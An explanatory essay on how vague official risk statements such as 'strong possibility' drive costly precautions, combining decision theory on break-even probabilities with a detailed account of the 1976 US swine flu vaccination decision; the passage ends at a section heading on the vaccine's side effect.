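# Vague official risk warnings and costly precaution: the 1976 swine flu program, comparable cases and AI policy

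## How words about risk lead to action

Governments and companies sometimes have to pay for a precaution, such as buying vaccine for a whole population or holding back a product, before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The people who decide are rarely experts in the subject, so they depend on experts for the odds, and experts mostly answer in words. A verbal probability is a word or phrase that stands for a chance, such as "likely" or "strong possibility". An official risk statement is a description of how likely or how bad a danger is, made by a leader, agency or company with public authority, and other people act on it. In 1976 US officials wrote of a "strong possibility" of a swine flu pandemic. Most of the government's flu advisers privately put the chance at 2 to 20 percent, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. Since 2023 leaders of AI companies have warned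 of far larger harms, sometimes in equally vague language.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had reviewed the draft. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after the estimate came out what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

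That second discovery shook Kent more than the first. Writers often fail to make themselves clear to readers, but here the writers had worked over a sentence with about twenty specialists and signed it without agreeing on what it meant. A follow-up estimate the same year repeated the phrase and said that new developments gave it "added emphasis". Readers still could not tell whether the odds had gone from 20 to 30 percent or from 70 to 80.

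Kent suspected that the vagueness was partly evasion. Phrases like "serious possibility" sound definite but commit the writer to nothing, and he called them an "expression of avoidance".

David Wark, who had consulted Kent, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers and reported the results in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. For "probably", 90 percent of the analysts gave a figure within ten points of the most common answer, 75 percent. For "serious possibility", only 49 percent came that close to the most common answer, and the answers ranged from about 25 to 95 percent. The analysts therefore agreed fairly well on the meaning of some verbal probabilities, but not on "serious possibility". Policy officers tended to assign lower odds than analysts did, though for "serious possibility" their most common answer was higher, at 70 percent against the analysts'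 60.

Sixty years on, readers still disagree about what such phrases mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread, even though British officials define it as 40 to 50 percent. The participants were self-selected, so the exact spread may not hold for cabinet members, but Wark's findings on professionals give little reason to expect closer agreement among them.

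The word "possible" may be part of the trouble. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that readings of the word range from 17 to 89 percent and average 42 percent. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), readers split into a group near zero and a group near 50 percent. The first group seems to take the word to mean "it can't be ruled out", and the second "it could go either way". Adding "serious" or "strong" before it raises both readings by an unknown amount.

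### Four things in one phrase

A warning can carry up to four separate messages: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how good the evidence is, and what somebody ought to do. A loose phrase can combine several of them without distinguishing them. In "There is a serious possibility of a pandemic," for example, "serious" could describe the odds or the pandemic, or it could be advice to take the matter seriously.

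Psychologists have found that the severity of an outcome affects how likely people think it is. When a doctor says that a patient "possibly" has some condition, listeners take the chance to be higher the worse the condition is. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) attributes this to politeness, because listeners assume the doctor is softening bad news and adjust their estimate upward. Training does not clearly prevent this kind of shift. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that even weather forecasters who have learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases vary as much as anyone else when the context changes. A reader who would dismiss a "possible" train delay may therefore take a warning of "possible" mass death as a forecast.

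Confidence in the evidence is different from likelihood. Kent illustrated this with an officer briefing on aerial photographs of a new airfield, who says that the runway is 10,000 feet long, that the airfield is almost certainly military, and that it is possible the owners will lengthen the runway. The first statement is as good as fact. The second is a judgment of about 90 percent, backed by strong evidence such as the military aircraft parked there. The third rests on almost nothing, since the owners may not have made up their minds. Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for cases like the third, where nobody can honestly give odds, and to forbid adjectives in front of it. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because "serious" implies that the odds are high when "possibility" is supposed to mean that they are unknown.

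A 10 percent chance of a disaster justifies spending a little on precautions but may not justify spending a lot, so the decision also depends on what the precaution costs, which no forecast includes.

### The break-even probability

Meteorologists use a simple cost-loss model for this. Jewson, Scher and Messori's *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) gives the example of an organizer who can cancel an outdoor event in advance at cost C, or go ahead and suffer a loss L if the weather turns bad. If the chance of bad weather is p, the average loss from going ahead is pL, while canceling costs C whatever the weather. Canceling is therefore better when p is greater than C/L. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent.

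Canceling a picnic removes the whole loss. Most public precautions remove only some of it, so the model needs one more term: r, the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Doing nothing still costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain, plus the part of the harm that gets through anyway, which is p(1 − r)L on average. Acting is cheaper when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, and therefore

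p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a precaution would avert half of that, so rL is $5 billion. Here is the average net gain from acting at three possible prices for the precaution, if the chance of disaster is 2 percent and if it is 20 percent.

| Cost of precaution | Break-even probability | Net gain at 2 percent | Net gain at 20 percent |
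|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 percent | zero | +$900 million |
| $500 million | 10 percent | −$400 million | +$500 million |
| $1.5 billion | 30 percent | −$1.4 billion | −$500 million |

Suppose an adviser uses a phrase that could mean anything from 2 to 20 percent. If the precaution costs $100 million, the phrase is precise enough, because acting at worst breaks even. It is also precise enough at $1.5 billion, provided the listener knows the range, because even 20 percent falls short of the 30 percent needed to break even. The listener needs to ask for a number only at $500 million, where the break-even point falls inside the range. That range has to include what the listener might hear as well as what the speaker meant. An official who takes "strong possibility" to mean 60 percent will buy the $1.5 billion precaution, because 60 percent is well above the break-even point.

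Vague words can also lead readers to underestimate a risk. On Kent's scale, "unlikely" meant about one chance in four, and his example was a Cuban attempt to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. He worried that readers would take "unlikely" to mean a much lower chance than 25 or 30 percent. In the table, a 25 percent chance easily justifies spending $500 million, and many dangers accurately described as "unlikely" are well worth paying to avoid.

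Uncertainty about severity can matter as much as uncertainty about probability. If a precaution costs $500 million and would avert half the loss, the break-even probability is 50 percent for a loss of $2 billion and 2 percent for a loss of $50 billion. Officials deciding whether to act therefore need experts to estimate the damage as well as the odds.

The formula also has limits. It assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen about a tenth of the time, and nobody can check this for an unprecedented danger. C has to include side effects and lost public trust as well as the money spent. And the formula minimizes average loss, although many people would rather pay extra to avoid ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated how much this preference matters for a hazard that strikes one day in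 thirty and costs a tenth of the loss to guard against. A forecaster should raise a false alarm on about 8 percent of the harmless days to minimize average loss, but on about 23 percent to limit losses in the worst months. His model assumes many independent repetitions, which one-off decisions about a pandemic or a new technology don't offer, but it shows that a cautious government can defend acting somewhat below the break-even point. How far below depends on the government's appetite for risk, and it can say so openly.

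### When waiting pays

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but often it is also possible to wait for more evidence. Jewson and colleagues give the example of an event planned for Saturday. Canceling is cheap on Thursday and costs more on Friday, but Friday's forecast will be more accurate. Whether to wait depends on both today's forecast and how much it is likely to change.

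Suppose the decision on the $500 million precaution could wait two months for laboratory results that will show the chance of disaster to be either 2 percent or 20 percent. Today the two look equally likely, so the best current estimate is 11 percent, just above break-even. Acting now yields an average net gain of $50 million. If the delay does no harm, waiting yields an average of $250 million, because half the time the chance is 20 percent and acting gains $500 million, and half the time it is 2 percent and nobody spends anything. The value of waiting is the difference, $200 million.

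Delay usually does some harm. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the gap between the value of the best action now and the value of the best action later. In this example, delay lowers r because a late precaution averts less of the loss. Waiting is still better if the late precaution would avert more than 30 percent of the loss. Below that, it is better to act now on the 11 percent.

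Stating confidence in the evidence is useful in a warning because it helps people decide whether to wait for more. An estimate of 11 percent based on a century of records will probably be the same in two months, so waiting for it to change only causes delay, but an estimate of 11 percent that averages two rival hunches may soon change. The new evidence must also be able to change the decision. If the laboratory results had been certain to put the risk between 12 and 20 percent, the precaution would have been worth taking at any figure in that range, and there would have been no reason to wait.

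A decision-maker can sometimes pay to keep both courses open. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) describes a host who can commit to holding a party outdoors or indoors, or set it up on the porch and move it on the day, at a total cost of $6 for a weather report and moving the tables. The porch plan comes out about $3 ahead of the best fixed plan. On the larger scale, if a two-month delay cut the share averted from a half to a fifth, a late precaution would no longer be worth buying. A $100 million preparatory step that kept the share at a half would bring the average gain to $150 million, compared with $50 million for acting in full at once.

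### Judging a decision afterward

For comparing cases, overreaction means doing more than the evidence available at the time justified, and underreaction means doing less, regardless of what happened later. Available evidence should include whatever officials could have learned by asking, such as a number that an adviser had in mind but nobody requested.

These definitions go against the strong habit of judging a precaution by whether the danger came. If a government is right to take a precaution whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent, about nine in ten of the precautions it takes near that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. So a precaution is not a mistake just because the harm never occurred. The absence of a disaster is also only weak evidence about who gave the better forecast. If one adviser put the chance of disaster in a given year at 2 percent and another put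 it at 20 percent, they put the chance of no disaster at 98 and 80 percent. Someone who initially found them equally credible should favor the first by only about 55 to 45 after a year without a disaster.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see what happened as having been likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some weren't told how it ended, while others read one extra sentence giving an outcome, often a false one. All then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been, given the account. Students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, and those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. In all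 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more probable if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the ending did not remove the effect.

Attempts to replicate *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* have had mixed results. The research-methods group FORRT lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect in 2021, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Hindsight bias is probably real but less dependable than its fame suggests.

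Hindsight leads people to judge some decisions too harshly and others too leniently. Fischhoff wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his research grew partly out of Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. Her book traced how people came to blame the Navy's commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that were hard to pick out from the noise until the attack made them obvious.

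## How the 1976 swine flu warning became a national vaccination program

Less than six weeks after scientists identified swine flu at a single Army camp in February 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate everyone in the United States. Joseph Califano, who became secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) the following January, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how this had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews, and tried to get at least three people's memories of each meeting. But they did the interviews after the program had ended, when everyone knew that no pandemic had come, so the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured could have led people to remember more doubt than they had felt.

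### An outbreak that stayed in one camp

Training resumed at Fort Dix, New Jersey, on January 5, in bitter cold and crowded quarters, and a wave of respiratory illness followed. The state laboratory traced most of its flu samples to A/Victoria, a strain already common that winter, but could not identify the virus in a few of them. One of these came from Private David Lewis, who died on February 4 after leaving his sickbed for a five-mile night march. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that the unknown virus was swine flu.

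CDC had good reasons to worry, which Neustadt and Fineberg set out in their opening chapter, *The New Flu*. The recruits seemed to have caught the virus from one another, not from pigs. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then going around, and leading experts believed such a change always brought a pandemic. They also believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

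The timing also seemed to fit. Pandemics had come in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists mistakenly believed in a cycle of about eleven years. On February 13 the *New York Times* happened to publish an article by Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu researchers, urging preparation for an "imminent natural disaster". In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratories in 1976, counts four recognized pandemics from 1890 to 1968, at intervals of 28, 39 and 11 years. The pattern looked regular in 1976 partly because scientists had misclassified the 1947 flu strain as a new type.

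Investigators then looked for more cases. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that thirteen soldiers at the camp, including Lewis, had fallen seriously ill with swine flu, and that blood tests suggested about 230 recruits had caught it (the Army's estimate in March 1976 was up to 500). But of 95 patients whose throats doctors sampled in the second half of February, 55 had A/Victoria and none had swine flu. Searches of the surrounding towns, other Army camps and foreign countries found no human spread. By March 10, officials knew that the virus could pass between people but had apparently not done so outside Fort Dix.

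By then the press was already linking the virus to 1918. According to the *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977* at the back of the book, the CDC official who announced the discovery on February 19 left 1918 out of his prepared remarks but brought it up when answering reporters' questions. The next day, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the possible return of the 1918 virus.

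### The advisers' private odds

On March 10 CDC's director, David Sencer, put the evidence before the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts who recommended vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg describe the meeting in *Sencer Decides*. Everyone agreed that a pandemic was possible. Kilbourne, attending as a guest because his term had not started, thought it very likely. Most of the others "seem to have thought privately" of chances between 2 and 20 percent. They gave these figures to interviewers later, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting.

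It is unclear how far the range can be trusted, because Neustadt and Fineberg do not report how many advisers gave a figure, and the interviews took place after the danger had passed. However, their *Notes* record that some advisers anonymously gave their private numbers to an academic survey a few weeks after the meeting, so at least some of the numbers date from 1976. The survey's estimate of the chance of further outbreaks was 10 percent, though by then more weeks had passed without a new case.

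Richard Krause, who had just become head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gives a very different account. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he recalls that flu experts inside and outside the government reached "a near consensus" in February that the Fort Dix virus was likely to start an imminent pandemic, perhaps one like 1918. Only one notable dissenter thought this unlikely. Krause was writing thirty years later, and he mistakenly writes that several soldiers died at Fort Dix, when only one did. But he may also be describing a different group, at a time when the searches had only begun. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, write only that the March committee considered a pandemic "a possibility".

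The most plausible reading is that most of the committee thought a pandemic less likely than not, while some prominent flu specialists thought it more likely than not. The exact limits of 2 and 20 percent are uncertain. Neustadt and Fineberg also write in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, that almost everybody except Kilbourne told Sencer a pandemic was less likely than not.

The committee did not try to estimate severity. One death among about a dozen known cases was worrying, and everyone had 1918 in mind, but nobody expected a repeat, because antibiotics would now save many patients. Dowdle, who attended the meeting, agrees that nobody there equated the virus with the 1918 virus.

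Reuel Stallones, dean of a school of public health in Texas, persuaded the meeting with an argument that did not depend on how likely a pandemic was. He said that a new strain was passing between people, that new strains had always led to pandemics, and that for once there was time to vaccinate everybody. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he concluded, "we have no choice." He later explained his reasoning with a table of four boxes, covering a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a program. Public health suffered avoidable harm only in the box with a pandemic and no program. This amounts to setting C, the cost of the precaution, at zero in the break-even formula p > C/(rL). Any chance above zero then justifies the program, whether it is 2 percent or 20.

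Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's school of public health, did see a drawback to mass vaccination. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people, especially into 200 million of them. Harold Schmeck, observing for the *New York Times*, remembered Alexander asking at what point in the preparations and the course of the disease the government would stop getting ready to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. "It was not answered," Schmeck said. Neustadt and Fineberg later put the question in a more general form, referred to here as Alexander's question: what evidence, on which things and by when, would make us change course, and to what?

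Alexander was soft-spoken and known for caution, and other members barely remembered him mentioning "stockpiling". Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not ask him to elaborate. The minutes record agreement that production "must proceed" and that someone should develop a plan for giving the vaccine. They leave open whether anyone would carry out the plan if no more cases appeared.

### Sencer's memo

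Sencer finished a nine-page memo on March 13. He addressed it to the HEW secretary, David Mathews, but meant it to go on to the president. It was the first official risk statement in the series that led to the vaccination program. Neustadt and Fineberg reprint it in full.

Sencer's estimate of the odds rises from one sentence to the next. He first writes that further outbreaks "cannot be ruled out", which the committee had agreed. He then writes that there is "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the coming winter, using the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. He based this on the new surface proteins and the lack of immunity, both of which the committee had known about when most of its members privately thought the odds were 2 to 20 percent.

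Sencer gave two precedents for how severe a swine flu pandemic might be, but never wrote which he thought more likely. A related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919, or more than 400 in every 100,000. The pandemic of 1968–69 had killed about 33,000, or 14 in every 100,000. The first death rate is nearly thirty times the second.

Sencer and Millar say that CDC deliberately underemphasized the 1918 pandemic and compared the threat with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. The memo only partly supports this, because its list of facts mentions 1918 second, well before 1968. They also remember the recommended plan as the second of four options, when it was the fourth, so their memory of the memo is not very reliable.

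The options were to do nothing, to make a "minimum response", to run a program entirely through government, or to combine government clinics with private doctors. Under the minimum response, which would have cost no more than $40 million, the government would have bought vaccine for 58 million people already in federal health programs and left everyone else to their usual doctors. Sencer recommended the combined plan, which aimed to vaccinate 213 million people in three months at a cost of about $134 million. He also argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness", and this argument would matter most in Washington.

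### One deadline for two decisions

Sencer wrote that the situation was "one of 'go or no go'" and that "a decision must be made now." The decision to make the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar explain that the roosters would normally have gone to slaughter at that point, and production could not have restarted for several months. The decision to inject people was less urgent, because Sencer's own schedule had injections starting around the beginning of September, more than five months away. He nevertheless combined the two into one decision, to be made before the roosters were slaughtered.

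He and his staff had a medical argument for this. A vaccinated person needed about two weeks to become immune. In that time flu could spread through a city, and air travel could carry it across the country soon after. Officials called this "jet spread" and concluded that stockpiled vaccine would reach people too late.

Officials also had to consider blame. Two senior colleagues from other health agencies warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat unused, the public would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked HEW about producing the vaccine first and deciding later whether to use it. Somebody answered "jet spread", meaning that air travel could spread the virus quickly, and he dropped the idea. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no point in making the president decide twice.

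CDC did not estimate the timing until May, in a staff study that Neustadt and Fineberg also reprint. The staff estimated that vaccinating the country, starting with no one vaccinated, would take at least 9 to 11 weeks. In 1957 and 1968, flu had taken 10 to 12 weeks from the first isolation of the virus to outbreaks in a third of the states. To protect people before flu spread that far, the campaign would have had to finish in 8 to 10 weeks, allowing two weeks for immunity to develop. Only some smaller states could manage this. The staff concluded there was "no acceptable alternative" to full vaccination.

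The same figures support storing the vaccine more strongly than the staff allowed. In both earlier pandemics, flu had peaked 14 or 15 weeks after the virus was first isolated. A campaign that took 9 to 11 weeks would have left people immune after 11 to 13 weeks, late for the first outbreaks but before the peak. Storing the vaccine and delaying the program for a year would have cost $7 million to $8 million. The staff also admitted that swine flu might spread more slowly than the earlier strains, though they thought their estimates of cost and delay were low. Waiting would therefore probably have led to some deaths in a real pandemic, but the vaccine would still have been of some use. Kilbourne never accepted this, and thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended his "unyielding position" in favor of vaccinating at once.

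### "Unknown"

Sencer took the memo to Washington on Monday, March 15. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, was in Cairo, so his deputy, James Dickson, spoke for him at Mathews's morning staff meeting. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's *Cooper Endorses*, Dickson described the danger much as the memo did, as a "strong possibility", and people at the meeting began telling stories about 1918. One participant said they had all understood that it might not happen, but many of them had stories about what it might be like if it did.

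Mathews then met with Sencer and Dickson and asked, "What's the probability?" Dickson answered, "Unknown." He could tell from Mathews's face that the government was going to act.

The answer "unknown" was correct in the sense that no data could supply a figure. But the experts who had met five days earlier had figures in mind, and Mathews, a cabinet secretary, was asking for one. "Unknown" lacked even the vague indication of likelihood that "strong possibility" had given. It could mean 1 percent or 60 percent, and a listener thinking of the 1918 pandemic could assume the risk was high. Dickson thought the risk did not seem "remote at all" to Mathews.

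Late that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director, James Lynn. "There is evidence there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall," he began. He described the virus as a return of the 1918 flu and added, "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976."

No adviser had projected this. Mathews had presented a possibility as a certainty and described the virus as being as severe as the one in 1918. The death toll appears to come from doubling the half million deaths of 1918 to account for a population twice as large. Neustadt and Fineberg could not establish whether Sencer had persuaded Mathews of these claims, whether Mathews had not thought them through, or whether Mathews wanted to impress the official who controlled the funding, but they suspect all three played a part.

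Their own example shows how much the merging of spread and severity matters. An adviser who had "2 percent" in mind on March 10 might have meant it for each question separately: a 2 percent chance that the virus would spread, and a 2 percent chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918 if it did. The chance of what Mathews described is then

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500. An adviser at the top of the range, with 20 percent for each, would get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25. Mathews wrote "will". Nobody knows whether any adviser did this sum, and it works only if the second figure is the chance of a severe pandemic given that there is a pandemic at all.

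Suppose instead that the experts had agreed on a 20 percent chance of a pandemic and left its severity open, as the memo did. The expected number of deaths would then be 6,600 for a pandemic like that of 1968 (20 percent of 33,000) and 200,000 for one on Mathews's scale (20 percent of 1 million). Mathews asked how probable a pandemic was, but an estimate of its severity might have told him more.

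### From the budget office to the Cabinet Room

Lynn's staff were suspicious of the request, and the briefing they wrote for Ford's meeting on March 22 separated the two questions again. They suggested that he ask how severe swine flu was compared with other flu, and how probable an epidemic was. According to an attached page of "Uncertainties", HEW's epidemiologists called the probability "unknown", and the deaths of 1918 might be a poor guide because doctors then had no antibiotics. The page also listed the question of what the scientific case against mass vaccination was.

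Ford therefore had the right questions on paper. According to *Ford Announces*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on these two days, Cooper was back from Cairo and now firmly supported the program. He "made short work" of the list, telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. He refused to give a number, "although once he offered 'one to 99'". That could mean a range of 1 to 99 percent, which rules out almost nothing, or betting odds, which imply a 1 percent chance.

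Some people in the room felt they had little choice. One remembered thinking, "That memo's a gun to our head," because Sencer's memo would leak if the president turned it down. Ford later explained his decision to interviewers by saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

Still, he delayed the decision two days to hear from a range of scientists outside the government. His aides chose them with advice from Cooper, who consulted Sencer. They invited Kilbourne, Stallones, and Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of polio vaccines. Nobody proposed Alexander, and Cavanaugh, who was assembling the list, had never heard of him.

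On March 24 Ford went around the table in the Cabinet Room and then asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. He offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to voice doubts in private. Many of the guests thought the meeting was staged and assumed that he had already decided. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that he later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. That evening CBS News reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the program was premature. Its reporters had heard this from experts inside CDC.

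Ford went straight from the meeting to the press room with Salk and Sabin. He spoke of a "very real possibility" of an epidemic and admitted that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be". But he said that "we cannot afford to take a chance with the health of our nation" and asked Congress for $135 million to produce vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". He did not repeat the figure of a million deaths given by Mathews, his health secretary, and was more candid about severity in public than Mathews had been in private. However, he named no circumstances in which the government would do less.

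### Why nobody would give a number

Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg explain in *Reflections* that doctors of their generation seldom thought in probabilities and disliked being asked to. Scientists used to settling questions by experiment thought it unprofessional to give a number that no experiment supported, especially to laymen, who might misunderstand it. Their evidence was thin because it came from only three well-observed pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. The experts who gave figures to the academic survey resented having to do so.

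This defense is weaker than it sounds, because "strong possibility" was also a personal judgment, and Sencer gave it to laymen without hesitation. Using words instead of a number only made the judgment harder to check. If one adviser says 2 percent and another says 20, somebody will ask why they differ and both will have to give reasons, which won't happen if both say "possible".

Neustadt and Fineberg point out that one expert who expects a mild pandemic and another who thinks a severe one is possible but unlikely can both vote for vaccination without discovering that they disagree. Some of the experts may have preferred to avoid that discussion. Neustadt and Fineberg ask, "Who wants the argument?" and answer that perhaps only the decision-maker does.

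### Did vague wording cause the decision?

The descriptions of the risk changed at almost every link. From March 13 on, the proposal did not.

| Date | Source of the statement | Likelihood | Severity | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Advisory committee | Possible | No estimate | Make vaccine and plan its use |
| March 13 | Sencer's memo | "Strong possibility" | Deaths of 1918 and 1968, no forecast | Vaccinate everyone |
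| March 15 | Dickson to Mathews | "Unknown" | No estimate | Vaccinate everyone |
| March 15 | Mathews to Lynn | "Will" | One million deaths | Vaccinate everyone |
| March 22 | Cooper to Ford | "Unknown" | Possible repeat of 1918 | Vaccinate everyone |
| March 24 | Ford to the public | "Very real possibility" | "No one knows" | Vaccinate everyone |

Nobody hesitated after the downgrade from "strong possibility" to "unknown", which suggests that the wording was not driving the decision. Mathews told his interviewers that "unknown" meant at least a chance greater than zero, and that this was enough. He said no politician could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that the probability had been "just two or five percent, you know, so why spend the money". He raised these figures, which were at the low end of the advisers' range, without prompting, and said they would not have stopped him.

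Several others also wanted the program for reasons that had little to do with the level of risk. Mathews liked immunization programs and would have welcomed this one "even had the risk seemed far away", as *Cooper Endorses* reports. Cooper wanted Americans to take prevention seriously, and Salk saw a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap". Neustadt and Fineberg concede that in March 1976 some positive response was "a sure thing".

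Mathews was defending his own decision, and his argument supports less than he claimed. A 5 percent chance of a pandemic is a poor excuse for doing nothing, and doing nothing may well have been impossible to defend at an election. But the government had options between doing nothing and injecting 213 million people. A president who had bought the vaccine and promised to use it as soon as swine flu appeared anywhere else could have faced the voters fairly comfortably. Mathews's remark explains why the government acted, but not why it committed itself in March to injections that would start in the fall.

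The vagueness did more damage after March, because a probability described as "unknown" cannot be revised down. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Cooper had told Ford the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, and that experts had given a coming pandemic an 80 percent chance of appearing somewhere in the world by July. By July there was no sign of one. The chance that a pandemic was coming but had stayed hidden was 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent, against the original 90 percent chance that none was coming. The revised estimate is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 percent. Any other starting number would also have had to fall as the quiet months went by. Cooper kept telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which was as true in July as in March. Neustadt and Fineberg write that on those terms Ford "was stuck," as anyone would be.

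Neustadt and Fineberg say officials should have written down in March everything the plan depended on. Besides a pandemic, it needed eggs that yielded plenty of vaccine, one dose per person, cooperative states and no trouble over legal liability. Officials could then have checked each assumption as the facts came in. If they refused to attach probabilities, Alexander's question would have been the second-best option. Neustadt and Fineberg also suggest a trigger, an event named in advance that starts or stops a measure, which in this case could have been a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer may have feared that a hostile budget office or a White House in the middle of an election campaign would block the injections later, and a trigger would have addressed that fear.

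Others changed their minds or held back on the same evidence. In April, the World Health Organization left each vaccine-producing country to decide for itself. According to Dowdle, the prevailing view in Britain, and probably in the rest of Europe, favored caution about both stockpiling and vaccination. Sabin, who had stood next to Ford in March, called in May for storing the vaccine until there was a new outbreak.

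In Washington and Atlanta, however, explicit analysis did not have the effect Neustadt and Fineberg hoped for. Alexander suggested again in May that the final decision could wait for another outbreak, and the committee again disagreed. CDC's staff then compared storage with immediate vaccination week by week, and the comparison did not change their position. They had counted the weeks, the injector guns and the cost of refrigeration, but still had not estimated how likely a pandemic was. By then the president had also promised the vaccine on television, and one lesson Sencer and Millar later drew was that a presidential initiative is harder to modify or stop.

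## What the 1976 program cost and whether it was an overreaction

No second outbreak of swine flu followed the one at Fort Dix. The government vaccinated about 45 million people anyway, then stopped in December 1976 because the vaccine appeared to be causing a paralyzing illness. Whether this was an overreaction depends on whether the program went further than the evidence justified in March, when Ford committed the government to it, and in October, when the injections began, rather than on whether a pandemic came.

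### Three months late

Congress voted $135 million for the program in April. HEW planned to begin vaccinating high-risk people, mainly the old and the chronically ill, in July, and to reach everybody else by the end of November. In *The Swine Flu Program* (1977), Comptroller General Elmer Staats, who ran the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, attributed most of the program's delay to insurance.

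Between 1970 and 1975, flu vaccine manufacturers produced more than 70 million doses and faced fewer than 20 claims, and the largest settlement was $26,000. But courts had recently held polio vaccine makers liable for injuries because nobody had properly warned the patients, even though the makers had not been negligent in producing the vaccine. Insurers feared that a campaign aimed at 200 million people would bring a huge number of claims. One insurance official put the cost of defending them at $9.5 billion to $25 billion, even if every claim was baseless. The insurers excluded swine flu vaccine from the manufacturers' policies, and in July the manufacturers threatened to stop production and hold back what they had already made.

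An unrelated health scare ended the deadlock in Congress. On August 2, reports came in that men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia had died. Laboratory tests had ruled out flu by August 4, according to Sencer and Millar, and the illness became known as Legionnaires' disease. Congress still passed a law the next week that made the federal government the only party an injured person could sue. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest in *Reflections* that without the Philadelphia deaths the bill might have stayed in Congress for years.

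Meanwhile, several of the plan's technical assumptions had failed. HEW had counted on two doses from each egg, but one manufacturer averaged at most 1.3. Another company mistakenly made about 6 million doses against an older strain. Children turned out to need two injections, and when HEW settled their dose on November 19, there was enough suitable vaccine for fewer than 5 million of the 58 million healthy children aged 3 to 18. Ford therefore could not have kept his promise to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child" even if everyone had wanted the vaccine.

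Many people did not get the vaccine. Injections began on October 1. On October 11, news broke that elderly people in Pittsburgh had died after being vaccinated. Press coverage was intense, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. In monthly opinion surveys, the share of people who did not intend to get the vaccine kept growing. When the program stopped on December 16, it had vaccinated about 22 percent of the population. Staats gives the total as 45 million people, as do Sencer and Millar, while Neustadt and Fineberg write of "more than 40 million civilians". Either total is far higher than that of any earlier flu campaign.

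### The side effect

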